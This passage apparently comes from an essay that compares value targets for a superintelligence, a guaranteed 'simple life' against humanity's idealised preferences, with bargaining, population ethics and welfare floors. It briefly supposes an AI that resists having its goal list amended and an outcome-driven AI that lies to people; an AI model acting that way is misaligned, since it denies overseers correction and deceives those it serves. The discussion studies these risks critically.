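That is slightly worse than nothing, so the 1% can demand all the world's resources in return for not creating the hell. A group that makes up a fraction *p* of the population can do this whenever the hell is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as the good future is good, which is 99 times for a group of 1%. If the hell is 1,000 times as bad, the expected value is about −9, and the other delegates would accept a good deal of suffering to avoid it.

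Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from the lottery. But other rules have similar problems. Under simple majority rule, for example, a 51% majority that mildly wished to hurt the other 49% would get its way.

An AI might instead rescale everyone's preferences so that each person's scores vary equally across the possible outcomes, and then add the scores up. This would give a huge advantage to someone who wants exactly one outcome and regards all the others as equally worthless. If the AI compares 10²² outcomes, his favourite scores about 10¹¹ more than each of the others. For a person who likes half the outcomes and dislikes the other half, the difference between the two halves is only 2. Eight billion such people have a combined difference of at most 16 billion, so his preference outweighs all of theirs about six times over.

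Another proposal would permit only changes that leave nobody worse off by their own standards. Cederborg objects that billions of people will include both a heretic who doesn't want to be punished and someone who thinks an AI that leaves heretics unpunished is worse than no AI. No action would satisfy them both, so the AI could never act.

One critic answers with an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic have twenty cakes to share. The fanatic dislikes a heretic's getting a cake as much as he likes getting one himself. If he gets eleven and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2, and everyone is better off. This shows that many fanatics would accept a good enough offer, but not one who refuses every offer. Cederborg is probably right that at least one such person exists. But a rule that gives each of eight billion people a veto would be unworkable even if none of them were cruel.

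Cederborg's own remedy restricts which preferences count. The AI would count a preference about Ana only if the preference expressed concern for her well-being or if she would approve of the AI counting it. A fanatic's wish to hurt her would then give him no bargaining power.

Cederborg thinks this rule is incompatible with doing what humanity as a whole wants, and gives the example of Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles. Everyone else would prefer that he didn't like it. They all feel equally strongly, and nobody has any view about autonomy. An AI that did what the group wanted would change Dave, while an AI with Cederborg's rule would leave him alone.

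Cederborg presents the rule as necessary for safety but not sufficient, and it needs refinement. A zealot who wants to convert Ana by force may be sincerely concerned for her well-being. If Dave were violent, his neighbours' wish for the AI to restrain him would be a preference about Dave, but it wouldn't be for his sake and he wouldn't approve of it. The AI would have to treat it as a wish about the neighbours' own safety, and somebody would have to decide which wishes it may treat this way.

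Defenders of CEV can also reply that few people would still want to torture anyone after reflection. Cederborg answers that a few are enough under a bad rule, and that the belief that heretics deserve punishment needn't rest on a factual mistake. Another reply is that people's preferences have limits, so beyond some point a worse hell no longer counts as worse. That would restrict how much the fanatics could extract, but in the example they need only a factor of 99.

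The objection is strongest against particular ways of combining wishes. Under Yudkowsky's 2004 rules, an AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so 99% of humanity could presumably block a hell without offering anyone concessions in return. The individual form of the target also nearly meets Cederborg's condition, because the AI acts on Ana's wishes about her own life. But the parliamentary version circulated for years before anyone pointed out the flaw, which is reason to doubt that people would find the flaws in the next version in time.

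### Which mistakes could people notice and put right?

The worst mistakes would probably do more harm under the collective form of the idealised-preference target. An AI with the simple-life specification tries to keep Ana safe, healthy and contented even if its makers forgot other things that matter, while a faulty bargaining rule could lead an AI to make her suffer on purpose. However, the simple-life specification protects only people. If cruelty to animals were the most efficient way to feed everyone, the AI would have no reason to avoid it.

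An AI that followed humanity's idealised wishes would protect animals if enough people cared about them on reflection, but it might treat other beings badly. Arbital considers the possibility that, even after reflection, 90% of people would be willing to keep artificial minds as slaves.

Omissions from a list are easier to notice, since Ana can see that the mathematics department has closed. But an incomplete goal can look successful at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, but which optimises only the first two. Total value rises for a while, then levels off and falls below where it started. People may also adapt, so a generation that grew up without schools might be contented and not know what it had missed.

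When an AI acts on idealised preferences, a shocking result could be either an error or an insight. In an Arbital thought experiment, ancient Greeks build such an AI, inspect its plans and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. They lose the benefit of reflection if they overrule it, but a bug could destroy them if they refuse to look. One suggested compromise is to let a single person inspect the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop", so that the makers can't adjust it to their taste.

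Arbital also describes a longer series of checks for the case of the selfish majority. The AI first works out what everyone would want. It then works out what the project's contributors would want, but uses their idealised wishes only to approve or reject the first result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the wishes of anyone who would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors reject that too, the AI shuts down. These checks might stop a disaster, but they all take place before the AI acts, and they depend on the AI extrapolating the contributors' wishes correctly.

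A list is easier to correct in stages. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an AI can reach the best outcome if people keep changing its goal. At each stage, they tell it to trade the feature they currently care about most against the one they care about least, and to leave everything else alone. Suppose health, contentment, company and learning start with 40, 30, 20 and 10 units, and value is the sum of the square roots of these amounts. People first let the AI trade between health and learning, which gives each of them 25 units. Then they let it trade between contentment and company, which also gives each of them 25. These two rounds reach the maximum value of 20, although the AI never had a complete list.

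For this to work, the AI has to be able to hold the other goods steady, including any that nobody has thought to mention. It also has to let people change its goal. A superintelligence that faithfully pursued a fixed list would have a reason to refuse, because changing the list would usually mean less of what is already on it. Its makers would therefore have to include people's right to amend the list. An AI that follows idealised preferences can revise its procedure if people would want that on reflection, but it has to use the existing procedure, along with any flaws in it, to find out whether they would.

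## How much value would the simpler target give up?

Suppose the makers of a superintelligence describe the simple life perfectly, and the AI keeps everyone above the thresholds for as long as the Earth stays habitable. Everyone's life then goes well, but how close the world as a whole comes to the best possible outcome also depends on how many people there are, how other beings fare, and what happens on the planets nobody visits.

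In one possible world, ten billion people live much as Ana does, all of them on Earth. In another, equally happy people live in similar villages around a trillion stars. Nobody in the small world is worse off than anybody in the large one, or has any reason to notice what is missing. But if good lives make the world better, the large world is vastly better.

An AI with the simple-life specification has no reason to prefer the large world, because people who never exist can't fall short of its thresholds. The AI even has a slight reason to discourage births, since every child adds some risk of a shortfall and no offsetting gain. If people gradually stopped having children and the last of them died of old age, the AI would have fully met its specification. Its makers could add a minimum population, but then they would have to decide how many people there ought to be.

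### Measuring a future by gambles

To say how much a future falls short, one needs a scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, build one out of gambles. Extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1, where "best feasible" means about as good as things would get if they went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile. The value of any other future *F* is the probability *p* that makes these two prospects equally good:

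*F* for certain, or a chance *p* of the best future and a chance 1 − *p* of extinction.

If a fifty-fifty gamble between the best future and extinction is better than having *F* for certain, then *F* is worth less than half as much as the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5, and a "eutopia" if it is worth more than 0.9.

The scale only works for moral views that can consistently rank any two gambles. Someone who thinks a world of villages and a galactic civilisation can't be compared can't give a number. The scale also doesn't determine what anyone should do. A person can think a gamble is better than a sure thing and still think it would be wrong to take, because it risks other people's lives.

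Their test case is a future they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many different groups and cultures. Science and technology keep advancing safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds hardly suffer. The simple-life target requires much less than this. Ana's world might have no science, little variety and no protection for animals.

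Readers can place both worlds on the scale by comparing each with a gamble between the best future and extinction. For example, they can ask whether a 99% chance of the best future and a 1% chance of extinction would be better than having common-sense utopia for certain, then lower the chance of the best future to 90% or 60%. The chance at which the gamble and the certain outcome seem equally good is the value they give that world. Someone who answers 0.8 for common-sense utopia and 0.6 for a world of contented villages thinks the simple life gives up 40% of what was possible, twice as much as common-sense utopia. It helps to imagine the extinction as painless and a few centuries away, since otherwise the answer may mostly reflect a wish for one's own family not to die.

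Many people would presumably give common-sense utopia a high number, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit it is not intuitively obvious that it may be worth very little on this scale, as they believe. One reason to distrust the high number is that the best future is hard to picture. In *Actually possible: thoughts on Utopia* (2021), Carlsmith contrasts concrete utopias, which resemble the world we know with its worst problems removed, with sublime ones, which would be better in ways we can barely imagine. Common-sense utopia and the village are both concrete, so their appeal is obvious. The appeal of a sublime utopia is harder to see, because we either can't picture it or picture something like the pattern-bouncing machines that Carlsmith's imagined idealised self preferred to puppies.

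Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that habituation also misleads us. People often think one more thing would make their lives nearly perfect, then get it and find there is still a lot of room for improvement. The same could happen to a civilisation that reached common-sense utopia. This is a reason to think we overestimate its value, though habituation would also make people in the best future underrate what they had.

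### One galaxy out of twenty billion

The simplest argument that the simpler target would achieve only a small share of the possible value is about size. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, a civilisation from Earth could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value is proportional to the resources people put to good use, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. A world that stayed around one star would achieve far less, since those galaxies contain about 10²² stars. On this view, one chance in a billion of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed simple life for everyone on Earth.

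Bostrom made a similar calculation in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He assumed that an average star could support ten billion people, so the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around ours, could support 10²³. Every second of delay in settling it loses roughly a hundred trillion potential lives. But he concluded that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a thousand years of village life would give up about a millionth of a billion-year future, while permanent village life would give up nearly all of it.

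Soares also measures futures against everything the reachable universe could contain. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022) defines a "strong utopia" as a future that achieves at least 95% of the potential value. A "weak utopia" falls short of that, but is at least as good as a universe full of splendid, recognisably human civilisations. A "pretty good" outcome ranks below a weak utopia, but is at least as good as filling the universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. A universe filled with lives like Ana's would qualify as pretty good, but ten billion such lives on one planet would fall into one of the categories that Soares labels "meh", which are no worse than an empty universe. He was practically certain that a superintelligence that succeeded in acting on humanity's idealised wishes would bring about a strong utopia.

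Sending villagers to every star might not help much either. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all the others, just as the largest cities are far larger than most. They cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt he meant it literally. They also cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the best use of a star produced a thousand times as much value as a few villages do, a universe full of villages would have 0.001 of the value of a universe put to its best use.

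This part of the argument is more speculative than the astronomy. From people's memories of two intense experiences, we can infer little about what minds very different from ours could feel, or how many resources it would take to produce such experiences. One can reply that certainty isn't needed, because even a modest chance that some use of resources is a thousand times better greatly raises the expected value of the best future, and so lowers the village's share of it.

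### How many people, and how happy?

Population ethics compares populations of different sizes. On the *total view*, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level makes the world worse. *Variable-value views* combine total and average welfare.

Suppose an AI can use the same resources to support either ten billion people with a lifetime welfare of 80 each or a trillion people with a lifetime welfare of 2 each. A welfare of 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, and the critical level is 5.

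| View | Ten billion people at 80 | A trillion people at 2 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 800 billion | 2,000 billion | The crowded world |
| Critical-level | 750 billion | −3,000 billion | The small world |
| Average | 80 | 2 | The small world |

A variable-value view could favour either world, depending on how it combines the total and the average. The total view implies that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit found this so hard to accept that he named it the Repugnant Conclusion. Alternatives to the total view have problems too. The average view, for instance, implies that adding a happy person makes the world worse if everyone else is slightly happier. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that most people find plausible.

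The simple-life target has a problem on the critical-level view as well as the total view, despite what the table might suggest, because the AI could build more happy villages instead of a crowded slum. On the critical-level view, ten billion more people at a welfare of 80 would add another 750 billion, so a single planet still falls far short of the best future. One happy planet could be nearly as good as the best future only on something close to the average view, and only if its people's lives were close to the best possible.

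### Value as a product of factors

Size is only one thing that could go wrong. The last section left open whether the value of the future behaves more like a sum or a product. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a product is the better model. A world of happy, free people who are all clones might be far from ideal, and so might a world of happy, varied people engineered to be drones. They compare this to someone whose life would be excellent if she didn't have severe depression. Her welfare may be closer to the average person's than to what it would be without the depression.

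Their model treats the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, so the average value of the product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The other figures follow from the same assumptions:

| Future | Value |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.009 |
| Average | 0.031 |
| Better than 75% of futures | 0.034 |
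| Better than 99.9% of futures | 0.48 |
| Better than 99.99% of futures | 0.64 |

A future in the top quarter can therefore be worth only about 7% of the best case, which Moorhouse and MacAskill take to be 0.48. Their formal definition of the best feasible future would put the best case at 0.64, and fewer than one future in a hundred would then be even half as good.

An AI that gave people a simple life would improve on chance in some respects. Suppose value is the product of five factors: happiness, autonomy, variety, the treatment of non-human minds, and scale. If the AI scored 0.9 on happiness and autonomy and left the rest to chance, the expected value would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5³, or about 0.10, roughly three times what leaving all five to chance would give. But if it also kept everyone on Earth, and this reduced the score for scale to 0.01, the expected value would fall to 0.002. An AI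 that acted on idealised preferences and scored 0.8 on every factor would reach 0.33. If it scored only 0.1 on one of them, the total would fall to 0.04, so a single serious error would remove most of the value under this target too.

The treatment of digital minds shows how such a mistake could happen without anyone complaining. If people own these minds like software, vast numbers of them could live much worse lives than they might have had. If the minds get full voting rights, they may soon outnumber humans and run everything, which anyone who thinks human values are especially important would consider a disaster. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that questions like this often have no safe answer that every reasonable moral view would accept. The simple-life specification covers only people, so an AI could meet it by having billions of digital servants do the villages' work. If those servants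 had morally important interests, their treatment could outweigh everything good in the villages.

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat animals well would probably also treat digital minds better than average. At the other extreme, if all five factors always had the same score, the average value would be 0.17, and about 13% of futures would be at least half as good as the best. The truth is presumably somewhere between these figures and the ones in the table. The model also has no negative numbers, so it can't represent a future full of suffering that is worse than extinction. Avoiding such futures may be the main attraction of a modest target, and the model leaves out that benefit.

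In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5% to 10% of the value of the best future. His earlier estimate was below 1%. He raised it partly because people may deliberately aim for better futures or reach them through bargaining.

### Would a ceiling on value help?

People who find these numbers absurd may suspect that the fault lies in treating value as proportional to resources. On a *linear* view, a second galaxy of happy people adds as much as the first. On a *bounded* view, there is a ceiling that no future can exceed, so each addition eventually matters less than the one before. A simple example is

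value = *g* / (1 + *g*),

where *g* is the amount of good in the future and one common-sense utopia counts as 1. A single common-sense utopia is then worth 0.5, ten are worth 0.91, and a universe full of them is worth almost 1. If a world of contented villages contains half as much good as a common-sense utopia, it is worth 0.5/1.5, or a third of the best. That is much closer to what most people would say.

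Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most bounded views are demanding too. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, the good that exists elsewhere counts towards it. The universe is probably so large that it contains huge numbers of other civilisations, so humanity could add only a tiny amount to the total, and over such a short stretch the curve is practically straight. Filling 10²² star systems would therefore be about 10²² times as valuable as filling one, just as on a linear view. But this reply depends on the shape of the curve. If value were 1 − 2^(−*g*), each further utopia would add half as much as the one before, however many already existed elsewhere, and one utopia would still provide half of everything humanity could add.

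The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a view can prefer one option to another even when the second is at least as likely to reach every level of overall goodness, and more likely to reach some of them. The view must also account for the bad things in a future, which it can do in two ways.

One way to combine goods and bads is to apply the curve to each separately and then subtract. Suppose a civilisation fills every star system it can reach, but the equivalent of one star system contains as much bad as a common-sense utopia contains good. The goods are worth almost 1 and the bads subtract 0.5, so one part in 10²² removes half the value of the future. Such views are demanding in this sense, but that doesn't count against a small future. If three star systems were this bad, the total would be 0.25, and a single planet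 of contented villages with nothing bad in it, at 0.33, would be better than the whole galactic civilisation.

The other way is to subtract the bads from the goods before applying the curve. A few bad star systems then make no noticeable difference, and a good future becomes fairly easy to reach. But suppose a million galaxies of suffering balance many more galaxies of happiness, so that the future's value is 0. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would raise that value to 0.5, which is a strangely large increase for such a small change. If value has a ceiling but no floor, this kind of view may also favour extinction. When the worst future scores −10,000 and the best scores 1, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst cancels out the near-certainty of the best.

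Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that very few plausible views are easily satisfied. They show that each bounded view has an awkward consequence. But linear views have awkward consequences too, so these problems don't settle which view is most plausible.

### The charge of fanaticism

On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many philosophers call this fanatical and regard it as a reason to reject the view. One reply is that someone can rank the gamble higher but still refuse to take it, because they also hold a strict rule against betting humanity's survival. MacAskill grants that this doesn't remove the problem, because there is still something wrong with thinking the gamble is so much better.

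People could also split their confidence between views. Suppose someone gives equal weight to three views, one linear and two with a ceiling. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best outcome on the linear view and 0.8 on each of the other two, its average value is 0.53.

The result depends on a choice about how to compare the views. This calculation assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that around the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this assumption, anyone hearing the news should have given the linear view less than a billionth of its former weight in decisions about things on Earth, just when there turned out to be more at stake on it. They think better methods give the linear view more influence. Their example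 is a choice between two strategies:

| Strategy | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Under the simple assumption, the safe strategy wins easily. Adjusting the scales so that no view has generally higher stakes than another brings the two strategies close, with the safe one slightly ahead. Comparing the views in pairs, for instance by asking which of them agree about how bad suffering is, makes the ambitious strategy come out far better. Choosing between a reliable simple life and a riskier attempt at something better has the same structure, and moral philosophy has no agreed method for settling it.

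### People who would never have existed

Much of this argument assumes that it is good to create happy people, which many people doubt. Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that morality is about making people happy and is neutral about creating more happy people. On such a *person-affecting* view, only those who will exist anyway matter, so leaving 20 billion galaxies empty is no loss to anyone.

The view faces what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Small changes in people's lives affect when they have children, and with whom, so after a century or two a world of villages and a world of cities would contain entirely different people. If only those who would exist either way matter, hardly anyone born after that counts, and neither target could be better than the other for them. Most people who like Narveson's idea don't want to go that far, and want to say that if there are going to be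 future people, their lives should go well.

On that weaker version, scale stops mattering, but several other factors still do. Digital minds that exist can be treated badly, and people in the villages can live less well than they might have. Bostrom's 2003 paper adds that people alive now could have a large personal stake in the future, since they might live for an extremely long time if technology advanced fast enough. In that case, even someone who cared only about them would have a reason to want more than a pleasant village. The simple-life specification treats death from old age as acceptable, so Ana herself could lose most of the life she might have had.

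Someone who cares mainly about how each person's life goes can also object that a future with a tiny fraction of the best future's value may still be wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that many low-scoring futures would be wonderful in absolute terms. A score of 0.0001 means only that much more value was possible, and people in such a future could still be happy and have friendships worth as much as they seem. How bad it is to miss out on that much value depends largely on whether one thinks there is a reason to bring happy people into existence.

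### Would idealised preferences aim any higher?

An AI that acts on idealised preferences would fill the galaxies only if people, on reflection, wanted it to, and they might not. MacAskill expects that many people would not change their aims to fit what a long process of reflection recommended, and that some would remain interested in their own lives. If everyone on reflection wanted a good life for their family and friends and no horrors elsewhere, the AI would stop at something like common-sense utopia. The gap between the two targets would then be much smaller than the gap between a village and 20 billion galaxies. More wealth might not change what people want. Billionaires give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, around 6% of what their fortunes could earn at a 5% return.

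MacAskill answers that not everyone needs to want the same thing, because people can trade. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and a small minority want as much happiness in the universe as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. This works because most people have little use for a distant galaxy.

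Bargaining works less well between two groups who each want all the galaxies for different purposes, because each would lose a lot by giving up many of them. It could also fail if some groups got their way by threatening to create things that others hate. MacAskill still thinks that bargaining, rather than agreement, is the most likely route to a mostly great future.

He thinks we have almost no idea what the best future would look like, and that committing to any particular vision today, including the largest, would be a great mistake. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* likewise advises against aiming at a narrow picture of an ideal society, and suggests keeping a wide variety of futures possible. By this standard, a simple-life AI would do the most damage if it guarded the village so carefully that nobody could ever leave the solar system. If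 it looked after the people on Earth and left the other galaxies alone, the minority who wanted to go there still could.

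## Can the two targets be combined?

An AI that looked after people on Earth and left the other galaxies to anyone who wanted them would serve parts of both targets. Its makers could also combine the targets within each person's life, either by giving each target some weight or by guaranteeing everyone the simple life as a minimum and letting people's reflective choices decide the rest.

### Mixing preference and pleasure

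Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described a weighted mixture in *Very different very adequate outcomes* (2019). His imagined AI maximises

U(*q*) = *q* × Uₚ + (1 − *q*) × Uₕ,

where Uₚ expresses a person's preferences, Uₕ expresses her pleasure, and *q* is the share of the weight that goes to preferences.

Armstrong thinks any *q* between 5% and 95% would lead to an acceptable future. At 5%, people are generally happy, and the AI follows their preferences when this doesn't make them unhappy. At 95%, the AI fulfils any preference that doesn't cause huge misery. These settings would produce very different results over the whole future of the universe, but Armstrong thinks few people would risk the universe's survival to move *q* within that range.

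He is more worried about the extremes. With *q* near 0, people would be happy but would no longer matter as agents, and with *q* near 1, they might be miserable while the AI followed their preferences perfectly. He means preferences in a crude sense, where anything people choose or agree to is fine. Some depressed people are wretched but unwilling to change anything, and an AI that only followed their choices would leave them as they are.

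Suppose the AI can bring about one of three futures, each scored out of 10 for how well it satisfies people's preferences and for how much pleasure they feel. In A, everyone is in bliss but gets nothing else they want. In C, people get everything they want but hardly enjoy any of it.

| Future | Preference | Pleasure | Total at *q* = 0.05 | Total at *q* = 0.5 | Total at *q* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
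| A | 0 | 10 | 9.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 7.95 | 7.50 | 7.05 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 1.45 | 5.50 | 9.55 |

In general, A scores 10 − 10*q*, B scores 8 − *q* and C scores 1 + 9*q*. The AI chooses A when *q* is below about 0.22, C when *q* is above 0.70, and B in between. Most people would presumably want B, but the AI chooses something else at both ends of Armstrong's range. At 5% it chooses A, which matches his description of the disaster at 0%.

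A commenter under the post asked why 5% isn't already close enough to 0 to cause that disaster, and the example suggests that it can be. A superintelligence would have more than three futures to choose from, but this may not help much. Suppose it could reach any combination in which the squares of the two scores add up to 100, and so could always trade a little pleasure for a little preference. At *q* = 0.05 it would choose a pleasure score of almost 10 and a preference score of about 0.5. Because one point of pleasure then counts as much as 19 points of preference, people get what they want only when it reduces pleasure very little.

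The commenter also asked how much people would lose if preferences were all that mattered. If lowering *q* from 100% to 5% cut Uₚ by half, the loss would be as bad as a 50% risk of extinction. Armstrong replied that no value of *q* is the true one. People care about both things, their preferences are vague and partly contradictory, and losing something they value bothers them much more than a gain pleases them. He concluded that everything people care about should have some real influence on the future, and conceded that a weight of 1% or 5% might not be enough for that.

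### Helping whichever score is lower

Armstrong suggested that a *smooth minimum* might work better than a weighted average. An ordinary minimum judges each future by its lower score alone. A smooth one depends mostly on the lower score but still gives some credit for improving the higher one. With *p* for preference and *h* for pleasure, a common version is

S = −ln(e^(−*p*) + e^(−*h*)).

This gives about 0 for A, 6.7 for B and 1.0 for C, so the AI chooses B by a wide margin. Raising B's preference score by one point would add 0.62 to its total, compared with 0.19 for a one-point rise in its pleasure score.

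However, an AI that maximises a smooth minimum can overrule people who would gladly accept an unbalanced life. Suppose Ana would score 5 for preference and 8 for pleasure if she stayed in her village, and 10 and 4 if she left to do mathematics. The smooth minimum is 4.95 for staying and 4.0 for leaving, so the AI keeps her at home. An equal mixture would give 6.5 for staying and 7 for leaving, so the AI would let her go.

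Both formulas also need preference and pleasure to be on comparable scales. In a longer copy of the discussion, another commenter points out that doubled pleasure scores would describe people's happiness just as well but give it twice the weight. If pleasure ran from 0 to 20, the smooth minimum would send Ana to the mathematics department, even though neither life had changed. Armstrong answers that the makers could ask people to compare the intensity of their preferences with that of their enjoyments. He thinks the method needn't be very good, as long as it avoids crazy results.

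Pain might take up the first nine-tenths of a seemingly fair scale from the worst agony to the greatest bliss, because people can probably suffer more intensely than they can enjoy themselves. Cheering up a mildly unhappy person would then add very little to the total. A third commenter warns that the AI might leave everyone slightly unhappy all the time to satisfy their other preferences.

Another objection is that the pleasure term is unnecessary. People already want to enjoy their lives, so an AI that understood their preferences would give pleasure the right weight without a separate term. This is convincing if the AI can accurately work out what people would want on reflection. If it might get this wrong, a separate pleasure term offers some protection, but the AI could satisfy that term by putting Ana on a drip. The simple-life target covers more of what she would need if the AI misjudged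 her.

### A guaranteed minimum

One way to combine the targets is to use the thresholds of the simple-life target as a floor. The AI first makes sure that everyone has safety, health and company, then follows what they would choose on reflection. This gives the AI something to do once people are above the thresholds, such as finding Ben a cello teacher.

A floor on pleasure doesn't require anyone to decide how much pleasure a satisfied preference is worth. In the example with three futures, suppose the AI picks the future with the highest preference score among those whose pleasure score meets the floor. It chooses B for any floor above 1 and up to 8. If pleasure were scored from 0 to 20 instead, the makers would double the floor and get the same result. They could still set the floor badly, since a floor of 9 would leave only A.

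The floor also makes mistakes about people's wishes less harmful. In the earlier example, the best life was worth 10 and the simple life 8. If a floor ensures that a botched extrapolation leaves people with 6 instead of 0, idealised preferences have the higher expected value as long as the AI is right more than 50% of the time. Without the floor, it would have to be right more than 80% of the time.

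A floor on outcomes also takes away most of the bargaining power of people who want to hurt others. In the parliamentary model, the 1% who threatened to create a hell could demand everything because the others expected slightly less than nothing if the talks failed. If a good future is worth 1 and the floor keeps the worst permitted outcome at 0.6, the others can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.996 if the talks fail, so the 1% can extract concessions worth at most 0.4% of the good future.

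These benefits depend on keeping the floor separate from the AI's guesses about what people would want. If the AI is allowed to lower the floor whenever it predicts that people would agree on reflection, one wrong prediction can remove both protections.

But some people will want to go below the floor. Clara, once she has recovered, may decide to nurse patients with a dangerous infection. The AI has to stop her if the floor is a condition that everyone must meet, but if it is an offer that stays open, she can turn down the safety and come back to it later. An open offer respects her choice, and it also suits the hermit who doesn't want company. Clara has to turn down the offer herself, because if a forecast that she would do so were enough, the floor would depend on the AI's predictions.

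The open agency architecture, a proposal for building safe and very powerful AI, includes a floor that engineers would state formally. They would look for a mathematical property of the future that guarantees limits on some of the worst things and a minimum of good things, rather than try to specify what humanity would want on reflection. One suggested minimum is that everyone has access to enough resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living.

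Arguments for this include that people's informal judgements of outcomes are inconsistent, and that laws, which define bad conduct fairly precisely, seem to have greatly reduced it. A property of this kind might be very long, but people can check long documents. For example, at least three people have reviewed each of the billions of lines in Google's code.

A floor set at each person's previous standard of living works poorly for people who were badly off. It would secure Ana's comfortable life but guarantee a malnourished widow only the resources she already had, and children not yet born have no previous standard. It might still be easier to agree on than an absolute floor, since nobody would have to accept less than they have.

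### A floor under the AI's conduct

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose a different kind of floor. They argue that AI should not simply adopt people's existing values, because those values often keep societies poor, corrupt or cruel. Citing UNICEF, they report that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent "discipline" in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly.

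Their floor consists of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence, meaning that the AI solves the person's problem, is the objective, and the other three constrain how it may do so. Above the floor, an AI should adapt to people's customs and to their reasonable disagreements about values, such as how to weigh individual ambition against loyalty to a community. Ana's choice involves a disagreement of this kind, so their AI would lay out the considerations and leave the decision to her.

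The floor under Ana's welfare sets a minimum for how well her life goes, whereas Kazeev and Phan's floor restricts how the AI behaves. An AI can always satisfy their constraints by refusing to act, but that wouldn't satisfy a welfare floor, because Clara would still be ill.

The two floors also protect against different things. An AI that cares only about outcomes has a reason to lie when a lie would improve them. Kazeev and Phan point out that inflated confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to stick to it, and that exaggerated encouragement can get someone through marathon training. The same AI might tell Ana that she is more gifted than she is. Kazeev and Phan object that an AI acting on coherent extrapolated volition would deceive people if it concluded that humanity would approve on reflection. Their floor forbids deception even if people would approve of it, although the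 AI may still choose what to emphasise and when to say it.

They answer the charge that their floor is just another set of Western values by arguing that each part has an external test. For example, we can check a statement against the facts and judge advice by its results. They also argue that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal, and compare them to the "primary goods" in Rawls's theory of justice. Health and safety also help with most goals, so this argument supports a floor under welfare as well. The argument is weaker for company, because some people, such as hermits, can pursue their goals without it.

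Kazeev and Phan's floor may also require too little to handle one of their own examples, hitting children at home, which is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. An AI could tell a parent the truth about the harm hitting does, break no law, and still advise the parent on how to do it. They don't require an AI to carry out every lawful request, and they would keep existing safeguards against harmful ones. But those safeguards rely on a judgement about what is bad for a child, which is the sort of thing a floor of welfare would contain.

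### Different communities for different lives

The AI's makers could let people choose between communities with different aims instead of finding one compromise for everyone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick proposed a "framework for utopias", in which people join whatever community they like, live by its rules and leave when they want to. Some communities could provide a simple life, with regular dinners and little talk of careers elsewhere. In others, an AI could help people pursue whatever they would want on reflection. Ana could start in one kind of community and move to the other.

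Somebody still has to set the terms on which people leave. Nozick noted that a community may have paid for a member's education because she promised to use her skills at home, that she may have family obligations, and that it is unclear what she may take with her. The Supreme Court of Canada faced the last question in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), when men expelled from a Hutterite colony asked for a share of its property. The men had spent their lives in a community that owned everything in common, and the court held that they were entitled to nothing.

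A superintelligence could remove the financial barrier to leaving by giving everyone who leaves a home and an income. But if the village shuns people who leave, Ana may stay only to keep her family, and an AI that forced her relatives to stay in touch would be interfering with their lives. People who leave can also hurt those who stay. If a village needs 60 people to keep its school and common kitchen going and 45 out of 100 move away, the other 55 lose the life they chose.

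If each village sets its own terms, it can make leaving so hard that hardly anyone goes. If an outside authority sets them, the villages exist only on that authority's conditions, including what they must tell their members about life elsewhere. Dividing people between the two targets therefore still requires a common rule. The makers would at least have to guarantee that people can leave, know that they can, and have somewhere to go. This guarantee is another floor, and it resembles the condition of control in the simple-life specification, with the added requirement that people be informed.

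### Children born into a community

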